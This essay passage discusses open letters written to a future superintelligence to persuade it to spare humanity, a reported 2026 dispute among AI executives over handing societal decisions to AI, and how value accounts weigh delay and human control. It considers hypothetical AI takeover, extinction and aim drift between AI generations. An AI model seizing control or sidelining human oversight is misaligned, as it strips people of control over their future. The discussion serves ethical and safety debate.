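### Letters to a future superintelligence

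In case alignment fails, a few people have tried to give AI systems reasons to spare humanity. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote an open letter to a future AI. Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended it, hoping it would enter later systems' training data. The letter assumes that the AI neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms for something else, so it mostly appeals to the AI's own interests.

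It argues, for example, that keeping humans preserves options. The AI will learn a great deal and may one day find a use for them, and leaving the biosphere alone might take fewer resources than destroying it and rebuilding it later. Other powerful agents, such as aliens, rival AIs or the AI's own creations, may also judge it by how it treated its makers. If it establishes a norm of sparing one's creators, it may benefit from that norm itself. The AI might also be in a simulation run to test it.

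These arguments are reasons to preserve different things. An AI that wanted to keep its options open might need only frozen embryos and a good library. One that wanted to impress aliens would have to keep living people and treat them visibly well, though a few thousand might be enough. The letter also suggests that a handful of people in every few billion produce extraordinary ideas and works of art, and that human ways of thinking may complement the AI's. This would justify keeping a large population and its culture, but only while the AI finds human work useful.

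Another argument is that if the AI is not conscious but accepts that conscious beings matter more, it should let humans live at least until they have created conscious superintelligences. This fits the welfare-focused account, but it protects humanity only as a means and gives no reason to keep people alive once the new minds exist.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold. It might treat humans well in the hope that its own successors will treat it well, or preserve humans because it cannot reproduce some of their experiences without a biological body. Van Belle is highly confident in both principles but acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for any principle on his list. He also expects a superintelligence to put its own needs above ours, and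 this could easily outweigh the other principles.

A superintelligence probably would not need people to point out its interests. It could think of every argument in the letter, and probably of good replies. Text might have more influence on earlier systems, whose habits developers are still forming. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, in The American Scholar, traces serious discussion of writing for AI to the essayist Gwern, who thinks that writing online now could change the course of later systems. But the alignment researcher Adam Scholl told the magazine that the influence might fade as AIs came to rely less on what they had read.

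Gwern also hopes that a superintelligence could recreate individuals from their writing, even after humanity has died out. He thinks the recreation probably would not be the same consciousness, but it might still offer the world what the original person did. That could console a culture-focused writer more than a survival-focused one, because someone's wit might return without that person living again.

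Writing such letters could distract people from preventing a takeover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would otherwise kill everyone, and that a letter raises the chance of the AI sparing humanity by one in 100,000. The letter then saves 16,000 lives in expectation, which is a lot for a few weeks' work. But prevention work that lowered the chance of a takeover by two in a million would save just as many, and those people would also keep control of their future.

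So the objection is strong against anyone who could do useful prevention work instead, but weak against someone who writes a letter at the weekend. Häggström has evidently both helped write one and campaigned against racing towards superintelligence. Chakrabarti himself calls the exercise probably quixotic. Such letters would do real harm if developers treated them as a safeguard and took more risks as a result.

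### Ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills reported that some people at Anthropic believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. She also cited Amodei's remark that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

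Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will. He opposes AI governing society, but distinguished this from AI carrying out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). According to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

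Much of this dispute is about facts. Almost everyone wants fewer road deaths, so people who argue about self-driving cars can mostly settle the matter by counting crashes. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, criticises what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of society. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An engineer at a large AI company similarly told Teslo that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying.

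People who agree that humans should stay in control can also disagree about whether they will be able to. Boaz Barak of OpenAI suggests using monitoring and well-aligned AIs to keep dangerous ones in check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the alternatives to a handover, other than not building superintelligence, are either worse or too unstable to last. Showing that Barak's method works might resolve most of their disagreement.

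We can find disagreements about values rather than facts by supposing that an AI government would certainly prevent most deaths from war and disease, and would hand back power whenever people voted for it. Opponents of a handover who would accept it on these terms were worried about safety or permanence. Those who would still refuse think people should govern themselves even if they do it worse. Amodei seems to belong in the second group, at least in public, since he says society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security.

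Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders cast doubt on the disavowal. He cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show how many of those supporters would still want a handover if they thought people could safely keep control.

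The executives in this dispute were arguing about people who go on living but may no longer decide much, and none of them proposed that humanity should die out. On the survival-focused account, whether AI rule is acceptable depends on how much a good life requires control. Someone who counts only welfare should accept whichever government makes lives go better, and a culture-focused writer would not object to AI rule if the arts thrived under it. A person could therefore hold any of the three accounts and support either side.

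### Where the accounts agree

An AI that killed everyone, felt nothing and made paperclips would be a disaster on all three accounts, so supporters of each have reason to try to prevent it and to keep people in charge of how AI systems build their successors. Amodei says that without real supervision, AI capabilities could advance faster than people can control them or adapt to them. An unnoticed change of aims from one generation of AI to the next could destroy human lives, human culture and conscious experience.

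The accounts disagree less about delay when the machines' welfare is uncertain. Suppose someone who cares only about welfare sees a 50% chance that the machines would feel nothing (*v* = 0), a 40% chance that they would live nearly as well as we could (*v* = 0.9) and a 10% chance that they would mostly suffer (*v* = −0.5). The average value is 0.31. With the earlier numbers, waiting gains 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069, well above the 0.02 it loses. This person would wait, as would someone who put *v* at 0.

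They would not be willing to wait equally long, because the person who put *v* at 0 would accept a loss of up to 0.1. Better evidence about machine consciousness could also lead them to different decisions. If the first person concluded from it that the machines' lives would almost certainly be good, and raised *v* to 0.95, that person would stop waiting. The other would still want humans to survive, even after learning that the machines could be happy.
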